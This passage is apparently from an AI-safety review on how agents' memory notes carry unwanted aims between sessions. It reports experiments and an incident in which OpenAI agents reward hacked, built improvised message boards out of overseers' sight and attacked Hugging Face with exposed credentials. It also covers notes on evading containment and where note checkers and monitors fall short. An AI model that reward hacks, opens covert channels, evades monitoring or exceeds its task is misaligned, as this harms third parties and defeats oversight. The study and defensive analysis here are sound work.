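The second session may not always acquire an aim in the full sense, and may sometimes only follow a routine when prompted. Das and colleagues also ran the second session in conditions where the action was impossible, likely to be noticed or out of place. The agent attempted it in 32% of these runs, compared with 72% when the opportunity was present. An agent pursuing an outcome intelligently would probably have waited or looked for another route. Attempting the action regardless is closer to what Ward calls a trigger. In other runs the agent did wait, so notes may work differently across scenarios.

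### After a hundred unrelated sessions

An agent might do a lot of other work before it can act on an old note. Das and colleagues tested this with ten combinations of model and scenario. After the agent wrote its note in the first session, they ran 100 sessions of unrelated work, which could add to the memory but not delete from it. After every ten of these sessions, they checked in eight runs whether the aim still had an effect.

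The memory grew considerably in eight of the ten combinations, and five of those eight still had an action rate close to the maximum after 100 sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 each took the unwanted action nearly every time, even though their memories had gained about 58 kilobytes (roughly 10,000 words) of other notes.

The aim faded in the other three scenarios, which were the most harmful in this test. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a note from the first session about copying its own weights to an outside computer. In the eleventh unrelated session, the agent added a warning that the note was malicious, and it stopped acting on the note. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 had inherited a plan to decrypt clients' keys. In the next session, it checked the instruction against its surroundings and flagged it as inconsistent or planted. In the third, GPT-5 Mini never explicitly rejected a note about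 deleting a backup, but acted on it less often as other notes accumulated.

So repeated use can give a model more chances to detect a problem, especially when the action is obviously harmful. The rule against deleting notes probably affected the results too. A real agent that tidies its memory might remove an unwanted aim much sooner or rewrite it as an ordinary office policy.

The aim could also pass between sessions through ordinary files. When the researchers removed the memory tools but let files persist, the first session still wrote its aim to a file 74% of the time. The second session acted on it in only 11% of runs, compared with 71% for the same combinations of model and scenario with memory available. The main obstacle was that the second session had to find and open the file, whereas the harness had loaded the memory automatically. Claude Haiku 4.5 had passed on aims in 15 scenarios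 with the memory tool but did so in none without it. Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped doing so in only one of its scenarios.

### An aim that came from a prompt

In all of these runs, the unwanted aim came from a prompt that the researchers wrote or selected, not from training. An audit of the model with neutral instructions and an empty memory would correctly have found nothing, because the model did not pursue the aim on its own.

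The researchers also searched for effective prompts, starting with a handwritten one for each combination of model and scenario. Another model produced eight variations per round for up to six rounds, and the search ended early if a prompt succeeded in at least half of its runs. The researchers then ran the best prompt eight more times and reported that result. The 58% figure is therefore a success rate for prompts chosen because they were effective.

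To estimate how often an aim would pass between sessions in ordinary use, one would need two more quantities. Let $q$ be the probability that a session develops such an aim without anyone supplying it, and let $o$ be the probability that a later session has the opportunity to act. If $s$ is the probability that the aim gets into the memory and a later session with the opportunity acts on it, the overall probability is

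$$q \times s \times o.$$

Das and colleagues fixed $q$ and $o$ at 1 and measured $s$. If $q$ were one in 100,000 and every such aim met an opportunity, an $s$ of 58% would mean about 6 cases per million sessions. Nobody knows the real value of $q$, so this figure is only an illustration. It may also understate the harm, because a single note can influence many later sessions.

A trained aim might behave quite differently. If training gave a model the aim of avoiding replacement, that aim would be present in the second session too, and the note might only need to record a plan. Such a model might also hide its aim from the people reading its notes. But training could instead produce a vague tendency that never leads to a clear instruction. The values-only prompts are slightly closer to a trained aim, since the agent had to infer what to do, but they still put the values into the context. Das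 and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish how trained aims would behave.

### Summaries, ratings and ideas that spread

A note can become dangerous even when its author has no unwanted aim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent condenses a conversation into short notes. Suppose somebody other than the user mentions that the user lives in Seattle. The agent may store "The user lives in Seattle", and in a later session it may update the user's profile as if the user had confirmed it.

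The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations in which the claim and the later task were identical. In one version the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the action. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models, and in 48 of the 49 combinations, some unauthorised claims became notes that implied more authority than their source had. On average, this happened to 17.8% of the unauthorised claims. The rate was this low only because the agents usually left the claims out of their notes. They misrepresented about two thirds of the ones they kept.

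When the researchers supplied notes without any record of their source, models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorised it and 49.4% of cases where the user had. The rates were close because the notes gave the models no way to tell the two situations apart. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, labelling each note with its authority reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. The agent still completed about 40% of the authorised tasks.

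Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested whether bias in a reward system could spread through memory. An evaluator biased towards long answers selected the responses that went into a memory store, and another agent later drew on them. The bias spread on DeepSeek V4-Chat, an older model, but not on its successor, V4-Pro, or on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Liu tested only once. A bias towards citing authorities did not spread in any of the 15 controlled runs. Summarising the memories reduced the length effect by 84%, probably because summaries are short. These narrow results from a single researcher give little reason to expect biases to spread through memory in general.

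Notes can also move between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) searched for ideas that agents would adopt, save and pass on. They had another language model rewrite candidate texts over many rounds and kept the ones that spread best. Some texts promoted a harmless cause such as whale conservation, while others promoted AI dominance over people or called for a specific action, such as deleting a user's files.

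In the main test, an agent carrying the idea exchanged messages with one that had never seen it. The harness then wiped their contexts, so the idea survived only if the second agent had written it to a file. Some texts spread through ten steps, but their content often changed. One that began as an argument for American dominance turned into a remark about depending on a certain kind of computer system. The texts that kept their content usually included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones.

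In the tests of texts that called for a specific action, agents passed the text on in 55% of encounters if they had saved it in SOUL.md, the file that the harness loads into their standing instructions. The rate was only 17% if they had saved it in another file, mostly because they never mentioned the idea to the next agent. An idea that spreads with probability $p$ per encounter tends to multiply if each carrier meets more than $1/p$ new agents, which is about two at the first rate and six at the second.

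A brief warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's SOUL.md, protected the agent almost completely. It still worked when the researchers tried to develop texts to overcome it, and agents with the warning often persuaded the other agent to remove the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Their method produced only one text that spread through posts on a simulated social network, and that text was only partly successful and relied on an infected installation program.

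The warning might protect less well against the notes in the study by Das and colleagues. An instruction to copy a text and pass it on is unusual and easy to describe in advance, but a note about how to report missed targets can look like an ordinary policy. That may be why screening notes with a model before storage only cut the overall rate from 58% to 27%.

### The same notes in different models

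It would be easy to conclude from all this that the documents matter more than the weights. But every experiment that gave several models the same kind of text found large differences between them. The 40 cases from Shao and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because each model read identical memories. These are the numbers of unsafe answers in one run, with ten cases in each area:

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
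|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

These counts come from a language model judge, and human reviewers disagreed with it on at most two cases per model. An audit with an empty memory would have rated all seven models equally safe, but with the memories present, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 25 cases. Deleting the memories would have prevented every unsafe answer. Switching to the best model would still have left 14, though newer models may do better.

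In the table, a model's resistance to notes also varies by subject. GPT-5 gave no unsafe answers in sales but eight in customer service, and Claude Sonnet 4 was unsafe in every service case and in none of the financial ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that medicine and finance are more likely to trigger a model's safety training because the stakes are obvious. The harm from an unnecessary refund is less obvious. In one medical case, Claude Sonnet 4 advised a user with a gunshot wound to call the emergency services, explaining that the danger to life outweighed the poor ratings for such advice in its memory.

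The effect of labelling a note's authority also depended on the model. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models notes that had lost their source and attached a correct label to each note. Six of the models then took the unauthorised action in less than 2% of cases, but GPT-5.4 mini still did so in 33.1%. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the self-spreading texts without any warning, even when one was already in its own SOUL.md. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, so general capability doesn't predict resistance very well.

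The differences between models in the study by Das and colleagues are harder to interpret. The researchers searched for prompts separately for each model, so a low rate for Claude Opus 5 could mean that it resists unwanted aims or that the search did not find a good prompt for it. Their tests with two different models are more informative, because one model writes the note and the other reads it.

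In the scenario about copying weights to an outside computer, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on its own notes in one run out of eight and on notes from GPT-5 Mini in five. In a scenario about destroying a colleague's unfinished work, it acted in two runs out of eight with its own notes and in all eight with notes from Gemini 3.6 Flash. The first difference could be chance, but the second is too large to dismiss easily, even though the researchers picked both examples from a larger set. In most cases where a model acted more often on another model's notes, it also took the action almost every time when the researchers wrote the note. It had looked safer with its own notes mainly because it rarely wrote a dangerous one.

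An audit that let GPT-5.6 Sol build up its own memory could therefore miss how it would behave with memory inherited from another model. Such inheritance could occur whenever a company upgrades its agent and keeps the old files. An audit of the new model could include tests with its predecessor's notes, but the auditor would need access to them.

The experiments strongly support the claim that a clean result with an empty memory doesn't cover the same model with notes. They give much weaker support to the claim that aims are stored mainly in documents. In the clearest cases, the aim came from the researchers' prompts or from standing instructions about customer ratings, and the weights strongly influenced whether a model adopted it. None of these studies trained an aim into a model and then examined what it wrote. Anthropic's exercise with the model that inserts bugs came closer, but there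 using a memory file triggered a trained behaviour. A more direct test would be to train an aim into one model, give its notes to a copy without that training, and separately delete the notes to see whether the trained model wrote them again.

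## Incidents in which agents' notes influenced later sessions

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, after coordinating through messages they had left for one another. Unlike in the experiments by Das and colleagues, nobody had planted an aim in the messages. The incident therefore offers evidence about what agents write and pass on when no researcher has arranged it. However, it had no control group, and several causes operated at once.

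OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

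The most complete outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for them. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they read.

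### A request for help that became a message board

All the agents could install software from one shared store. On 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it was meant to use could not reveal the flag. It had noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could see the folders' names, so it created a folder and used its name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in this way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

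These folder names were external documents, since they outlasted the sessions that produced them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces such boards to notes that agents left during training, usually as external memory. Another agent would find a note and realise that it could use the same place to communicate. Harnesses often prompt agents to save notes, and this can turn into communication as soon as two agents can reach the same storage.

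About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task found the board. It had a much larger budget, so the first agent sent it a compressed file of notes and let it take over the research. Some of the notes simply recorded progress on the task. For example, the second agent learned from them that the first had already inspected a piece of source code, so it skipped that step. The second agent went on to coordinate much of the work on the board. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to it.

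The first agent also passed on a false belief. Agents had quickly worked out how to compute the flags without solving their tasks, but after reading the ExploitGym paper, they thought the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. The first agent told its successor so. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, many spent days looking for a way to get past the check they expected, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

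The belief about the grader, like the shop's refund note, contained no instruction, but it probably influenced the agents' work more than most of the orders on the board did.

### Why agents joined the attack

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The attack began in earnest the next morning. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

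This figure may overstate the board's influence, because the 533 agents were not a random sample. Most found the board because they were stuck and already looking for a way to cheat. There is no comparison group of agents that were equally stuck but never saw the messages, so the share that would have attacked Hugging Face without them is unknown.

The agents' stated reasons give some indication of what the messages contributed. METR had an analysis agent label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each:

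| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents joined because the attack seemed useful for passing their own test, which was already their aim. The messages mainly changed what the agents expected an attack to achieve, and less often changed their aims.

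In some cases the messages seem to have changed the agents' aims as well. Coordinators on the board recruited agents for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but might teach the others something. One recruit reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Several recruits believed that they had already spoiled their own scores and so had little to lose. Still, OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns of misalignment behind the incident, along with reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible and unauthorised communication. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had started with an exploit challenge and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

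Messages could also weaken an agent's restraint. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. A different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

Occasionally a message had the opposite effect. One agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to some data. Another replied that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Without being prompted, a few agents limited what they did, and at least one decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. But in all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a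 human, and none did. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

### What training and the tasks contributed

OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, training had also rewarded it for going out of bounds. When the intended tools did not work, agents sometimes probed the computer systems around them, found another route to the answer and received a reward for it. This probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

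The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant during the same run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this behaviour generalised from legitimate training in which agents work together through an official tool.

Some of this training took place while an earlier message board existed in the same store. In May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left the note "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", and others soon began leaving requests too. OpenAI thinks that training then reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model in July. If so, shared text helped shape the weights. An auditor who treats $w$ as fixed and only $m$ as changing would miss this, because what agents do with $m$ can alter $w$ while the model is still in training.

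The choice of tasks also mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to take part in the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The same weights would probably have caused far less trouble with solvable tasks and small budgets.

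### What happened when OpenAI erased the board

OpenAI accidentally tested whether its agents would recreate deleted text. Heavy use by agents had made the shared store unavailable by 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the old messages. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents built a new board, using folder names because OpenAI had closed some of the earlier routes.

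The old messages could not have contained instructions to do this, so the tendency to build a board must have come from the weights or from the conditions of the test. The evidence about training makes the weights a likely source. The agent that started the main board did not know that other agents had begun a smaller one about five hours earlier, so agents in the same position apparently came up with the same idea more than once.

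On 19 July, by contrast, agents running on a different internal model with different post-training found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. They used them to regain administrator access to it. OpenAI does not report whether they would have sought that access without finding the files, so the incident does not clearly show how much the files contributed. But the files let agents on the second model build on the work of agents on the first, and withdrawing the first model would not have prevented that.

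Stored text also helped individual agents continue after interruptions. An agent's environment sometimes crashed and returned the agent to an earlier state, with no memory of its recent work. Its messages stayed on the board, and some agents seem to have backed up their notes there for this reason. One agent found messages that it did not remember sending.

### The same test with production instructions

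After the incident, OpenAI created an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places at the start of the context) than when it ran with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one part of its report and as Codex's in another. The Codex instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

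This strongly supports the premise that behaviour depends on context as well as weights. It also means that a test under one set of instructions can be badly misleading about behaviour under another. An auditor who used the research prompts would have greatly overestimated the danger to an ordinary customer, while one who used the production setup would have missed nearly all of the danger in OpenAI's own research environment, where the attack began. A certificate that named only the model would not distinguish between the two settings.

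OpenAI's report gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, and the harness changed together with the prompt, so the prompt's wording may not explain the whole effect. It is also unclear from the report whether the agents in these experiments could read messages from other agents, which could matter a great deal. In the incident, agents had explicit instructions to use only the intended flaw, but they spent days trying to get around those instructions.

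A lower failure rate for each agent may also give a large group only limited protection, because only one agent has to fail. If that agent posts its method where thousands of others can read it, they no longer have to discover it themselves. In July, one agent found the exposed credentials, and hundreds of others then joined the attack.

### Messages on a public website

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident while running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs, including the attempted supply-chain attack that Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated. One agent also left public messages on the code-sharing website GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the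 same challenge. The agent included instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them.

The choice of model seems to have made a large difference. AISI's figures imply that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. But some agents used what earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent. The same problem could affect any audit in which agents can write to a place that later runs can read.

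AISI also blames a faulty task prompt, which sometimes led the agent to believe that it could only succeed by exceeding its remit. But in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the information it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described tests by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research in which an early snapshot of the model left hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. The attempts would probably not have worked. More recently, Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes on escaping the company's constraints. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* points out that the notes could have been meant for either the same agent after compaction or agents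 on unrelated tasks.

OpenAI reviewed the models behind the Hugging Face attack and found that they sometimes abused compaction to hide cheating from automatic graders. OpenAI also observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but these did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see.

### Whether anyone could have had warning

A release audit would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. OpenAI now intends to evaluate such models as well. An earlier audit would probably have revealed little if it gave one agent at a time a solvable task. If the auditor had instead given several agents unsolvable tasks and a shared folder, they might well have exchanged notes and looked for ways to cheat. This is an inference, since nobody ran that test beforehand. Even a good test of this kind might not have predicted an attack by 700 agents, which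 depended partly on what a few of them happened to find and post.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related case, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

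The research model's training records did contain warning signs. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the model's reasoning and actions from training and found the rise in probing and in serious unauthorised communication. It used monitors that it had improved to recognise these behaviours, so it is hard to know how much an auditor would have noticed in May or June.

The messages on the board could have provided a much more specific warning. The first message on the main board appeared at about 23:00 on 8 July, and the agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. Someone reading the messages would have had more than two days to see agents sharing ways to cheat and organising themselves into teams. However, that person would have had to know to look in a list of folders in a software store, which is not an obvious place for an agent's notes. Many of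 the messages were also in a dense shorthand that METR's investigators found hard to interpret.

Yet staff had found the earlier board well before the attack. An internal team saw an agent using it in late May. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found that an ExploitGym evaluation was using the store as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not recognise the board's significance. In this case, finding the documents was apparently easier than recognising what they meant and getting somebody to act.

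OpenAI states that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring would be a third kind of check, alongside audits of weights and of stored notes, because it examines what an agent writes while it works. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned about cheating, but OpenAI was applying a new system to an incident it already understood.

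To be useful, an early warning would also have had to prompt action on both the model and the text. Clearing the store on 6 July left the same models free to start again, and shutting down the research model would have left its files for others to find. OpenAI eventually acted on both. On 20 July it disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and by 25 July it had locked down the research model's weights and stopped all use of the model.

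## What monitoring plans and memory stores can establish

Document monitoring means checking an agent's plans, notes and memory stores for unwanted aims while people are using the agent. It depends on people being able to read these documents, whereas opening a file of weights doesn't reveal a plan. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff came across an improvised message board in May and again in June, and could read it but missed its significance.

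### Aims in plain language

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made the general case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They consider agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and call a language model to reason about them.

When an agent learns its goal entirely from rewards, its designers may reward something slightly different from what they want, or the agent may learn a goal that earns the same rewards in training but leads to different behavior afterwards. Either way, the goal is hard to find in the weights. A language agent gets its goal as a sentence, so people can read it, compare the agent's plan with it and rewrite either one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents are much easier to align, and that their rise makes a catastrophe from losing control of AI less likely.

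Some mistakes in external documents can be fixed without retraining the model. If a shop's migration note gives the wrong deadline, for example, an engineer can correct it in a few seconds.

The sentence stored in an agent's documents may not state its whole aim. Developers now train language models heavily with rewards, so the problems that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to avoid can recur in the model that reads the sentence. The AuditBench model that favours Russia had no such preference in its instructions. Rewriting the sentence may not change the agent's behaviour either. In the hedge fund experiments by Menon and colleagues, Qwen3-235B kept pursuing its old goal after the researchers replaced that goal in the standing instructions.

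People can also misjudge a sentence they fully understand. "Customers who get refunds rate us higher" looks like market research, and a reviewer might approve it without thinking about what the email agent would do with it.

These replies weaken the argument but don't defeat it, because an agent that keeps some of its aims in text still gives people more to inspect than one that keeps them all in its weights. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that existing oversight techniques, including reading what models write, largely work well on today's systems. But clean notes show only that the checkers found no unwanted aim in the text they examined, and the weights may still hold one.

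### Finding every channel

Monitoring starts with a list of every place where one session can leave text for another. If $W_j$ is the set of places where session $j$ can write and $R_k$ is the set of places where a later session $k$ can read, the channels between them are

$$W_j \cap R_k.$$

This set is usually larger than the official memory store. The shop's repair agent can write to its notes file, but also to comments in the program, the names of saved versions, the ticket system and perhaps the customer database. At OpenAI, the set included the names of folders in a software store. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, removing the memory tool did not end the problem.

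Building the list from the agent's permissions is therefore safer than building it from the files that look like notes. The shop could also test the list by running a trial session in which an engineer has the agent save a harmless random string everywhere it can write. The engineer then searches for the string from a fresh session. If it turns up somewhere that isn't on the list, the shop has found another channel to close or monitor.

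Gaps in the list of monitored places make every later check less effective. If 80% of bad notes go to monitored places and a check catches 60% of those, it catches 48% of all bad notes.

### Checking notes as the agent writes them

The next step is to check each note before any later session can read it. Das and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the text of a note and classified it as benign or adversarial. The harness discarded the notes labeled adversarial, and the second session started with the rest.

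| Runs in which the aim passed between sessions | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 58% | 27% |
| Plainly harmful aims | 48% | 14% |
| Subtler aims | 68% | 40% |
| The 156 pairs used to compare defences | 71% | 34% |

The first row covers ten models in 20 scenarios, with eight runs of each combination. The next two rows each cover half of the scenarios. The last row covers 156 scenario-model pairs on which the researchers compared several defences.

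The check prevented a little over half of the successful runs overall. It prevented about 71% of them when the aim was plainly harmful, but only about 41% when it was subtler.

The check looks weaker if one counts the scenarios in which the aim got through at least once in eight runs. The average model had 16.3 such scenarios out of 20 without the check and 12.3 with it. This matters for an agent that writes notes every day, because an aim that fails to get into the memory on Monday may get another chance on Tuesday. If each attempt had a 47% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five would pass is

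$$1 - 0.53^5 \approx 96\%.$$

A team that only discards the flagged notes therefore wastes information. It should also find out why the agent wrote the first one, ideally before the agent writes another.

A better checker would miss fewer bad notes, but a checker that is given only the text can't tell whether a note is safe when that depends on where the note is used. Suppose a note reads "Delete duplicate orders before the nightly export." This is sound advice in the test copy of the shop, where the same order appears dozens of times, but in the live shop a customer may have placed two identical orders because they wanted two of something, and deleting one would lose a real sale. The checker has to give the same result in both cases because the text is the same.

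If the sentence is harmful in a fraction $\theta$ of the settings where it appears, the checker will be wrong at least

$$\min(\theta,\, 1-\theta)$$

of the time. With $\theta = 10\%$, approving the note is wrong in 10% of cases and blocking it is wrong in 90%. The two shop owners whose different instructions produced identical notes posed the same problem for the agent itself. To do better, the checker needs to know where the note applies, what the user asked for and whether anyone has confirmed it. Some of this information is available when the agent writes the note, but nobody yet knows what a later session will be doing when it reads it.

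### How many alarms are true

Bad notes are probably rare, so most alarms will be false even if the check is fairly accurate. Suppose a company's agents have written 100,000 notes, of which 10 are bad. The check detects 60% of bad notes and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It will flag 6 bad notes and about 1,000 good ones, so the share of true alarms is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.6}{10 \times 0.6 + 99{,}990 \times 0.01} \approx \frac{6}{1{,}006} \approx 0.6\%.$$

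These figures are invented. Das and colleagues measured how often bad aims got through, not how many ordinary notes the check would discard in a real office, so their results can't replace these figures.

An employee who opened 100 of these alarms at random would have a slightly better than even chance of finding nothing wrong in any of them. People who keep finding nothing tend to read less carefully and may dismiss the alarm that matters. OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged an alarm in June.

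About 99,000 notes would pass the check, and four of them would be bad. A note that passes therefore has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being bad, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the check. The check lowers the risk but falls far short of showing that the store is clean.

The check is still useful because it cuts the reading from 100,000 notes to about 1,000. A slower second check could use more context to examine those 1,000. If it kept 90% of the bad notes and only 2% of the good ones, about 5 bad and 20 good notes would remain, and one alarm in five would be true. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, so running the same model twice on the same text might achieve very little.

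Anthropic used two stages on a far larger scale after four incidents in which Claude had access to the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations, although its instructions described a simulation without it. The first stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

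So a large developer can review millions of records. The result is weaker evidence of how many incidents such a scan would miss. Finding four out of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 47%, and all four came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually alike. A web address is also much easier to search for than an aim.

### Recording where a note came from

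The harness can attach to each note a record of which session wrote it, what source it relied on and who has edited it since. The harness should create this record itself, because an agent that misunderstands its source will probably label the note wrongly too. If the shop's notes include "The owner approved automatic refunds" and the record lists a customer's email as the source, the next session has a good reason not to act on the claim. Such labels worked well for most models in the tests by Zhan and colleagues.

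Recording who wrote each note helps much less when the agent itself is the problem. Das and colleagues point out that defences against planted notes look for an untrusted author, but the notes in their study came from a trusted agent in an authorised session. A record of authorship would be accurate for such notes and would give no warning. An operator could treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, but later sessions could then make little use of the notes.

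Records of which sessions wrote and read each note are still useful after somebody finds a bad one. Suppose session 112 wrote the bad note, 14 later sessions read it, and 3 of those then wrote notes. An investigator would know which sessions to review and which notes might repeat the bad idea. Without the records, the investigator might have to search the whole store for an idea that later sessions may have reworded.

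### Checking again before an action

A second opportunity to check a note comes when the agent is about to act on it. By then the checker has access to the current task, the tools in use and the exact action the agent proposes. If the user has asked for a sales report and the agent proposes deleting live orders because of a recommendation in its notes, the checker can refuse the action or ask the user.

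Das and colleagues favour this kind of defence. They see the main problem as inherited information gaining unwarranted authority over later actions. They suggest extending the approval systems of coding agents to check whether the current task justifies the agent's next action, and training agents to treat inherited instructions as claims to reconsider. The SafeCommit controller also operates just before the agent acts.

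A check at this stage works without a complete list of channels, which is a big practical advantage. It can stop the deletion even if the idea came from a folder name that nobody thought to monitor.

The checker won't catch everything, though. Taylor describes watching actions alone as a baseline that works when the harmful action is obviously incriminating. A single £40 refund isn't, so the checker may approve fifty of them. Reading the agent's reasoning as well should help, since *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to a model's written reasoning outperformed those that saw only its actions. Experts interviewed by UK AISI disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards such as blocking or reversing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm.

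### A reviewer without the agent's memory

If an agent's notes have changed its aims, a second copy that reads the same notes may change in the same way. When asked whether the memory contains anything worrying, the second copy might agree with a worrying idea it finds there and decide not to report it. Redwood Research therefore proposes that the developer run another copy of the model without access to the long-term notes and have it watch what the agent does.

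The January audit tested the shop's model with an empty memory. The reviewer also runs without accumulated notes, so the audit is better evidence about the reviewer than about the agent after 200 sessions. However, the reviewer reads the agent's output, which the auditor never saw.

Redwood Research acknowledges two drawbacks. The reviewer may fail to recognise a bad action because it lacks context, such as the owner's ban on refunds without a receipt. The reviewer may also need more computation, because its context differs from the agent's and it therefore can't reuse the model's earlier processing, as a monitor with the same context could.

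The shop could give the reviewer some of the missing context: the current task, the proposed action and the official refund policy, but not the agent's own conclusions. This would not help if the problem came from training, because the reviewer has the same weights as the agent. The proposal assumes that the model was not badly misaligned at the start. A reviewer from a different developer would be less likely to share a trained aim, though it could have faults of its own.

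Redwood Research also suggests looking for unusual patterns in how agents use their notes. If most notes about refunds come up in five sessions a week and one suddenly comes up in 200, somebody should read it. Reviewers only need to notice that an idea is spreading unusually fast, without having to recognise it as bad. Useful notes spread too, so a high count is only a reason to look.

### Repeating the audit and resetting the memory

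An auditor can also repeat the model audit with a copy of the real memory loaded. For the shop, this means testing the model with $m_{201}$, the notes as they stand in June, instead of an empty directory or made-up notes. The test sessions must run on an isolated copy, or they will add notes to the memory that customers depend on. Real notes contain history that is hard to simulate, and they may make a test harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary work.

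A good result would support a claim about this model with these notes on the tasks tested. That is close to what the shop wants to know, but the claim goes out of date quickly. An agent can change abruptly between two tests, as one did in Shao and colleagues' customer service simulation. If the shop audits every 30 sessions and a harmful change is equally likely at any point between audits, the changed agent will run for about 15 sessions on average before the next audit, which may still miss the change.

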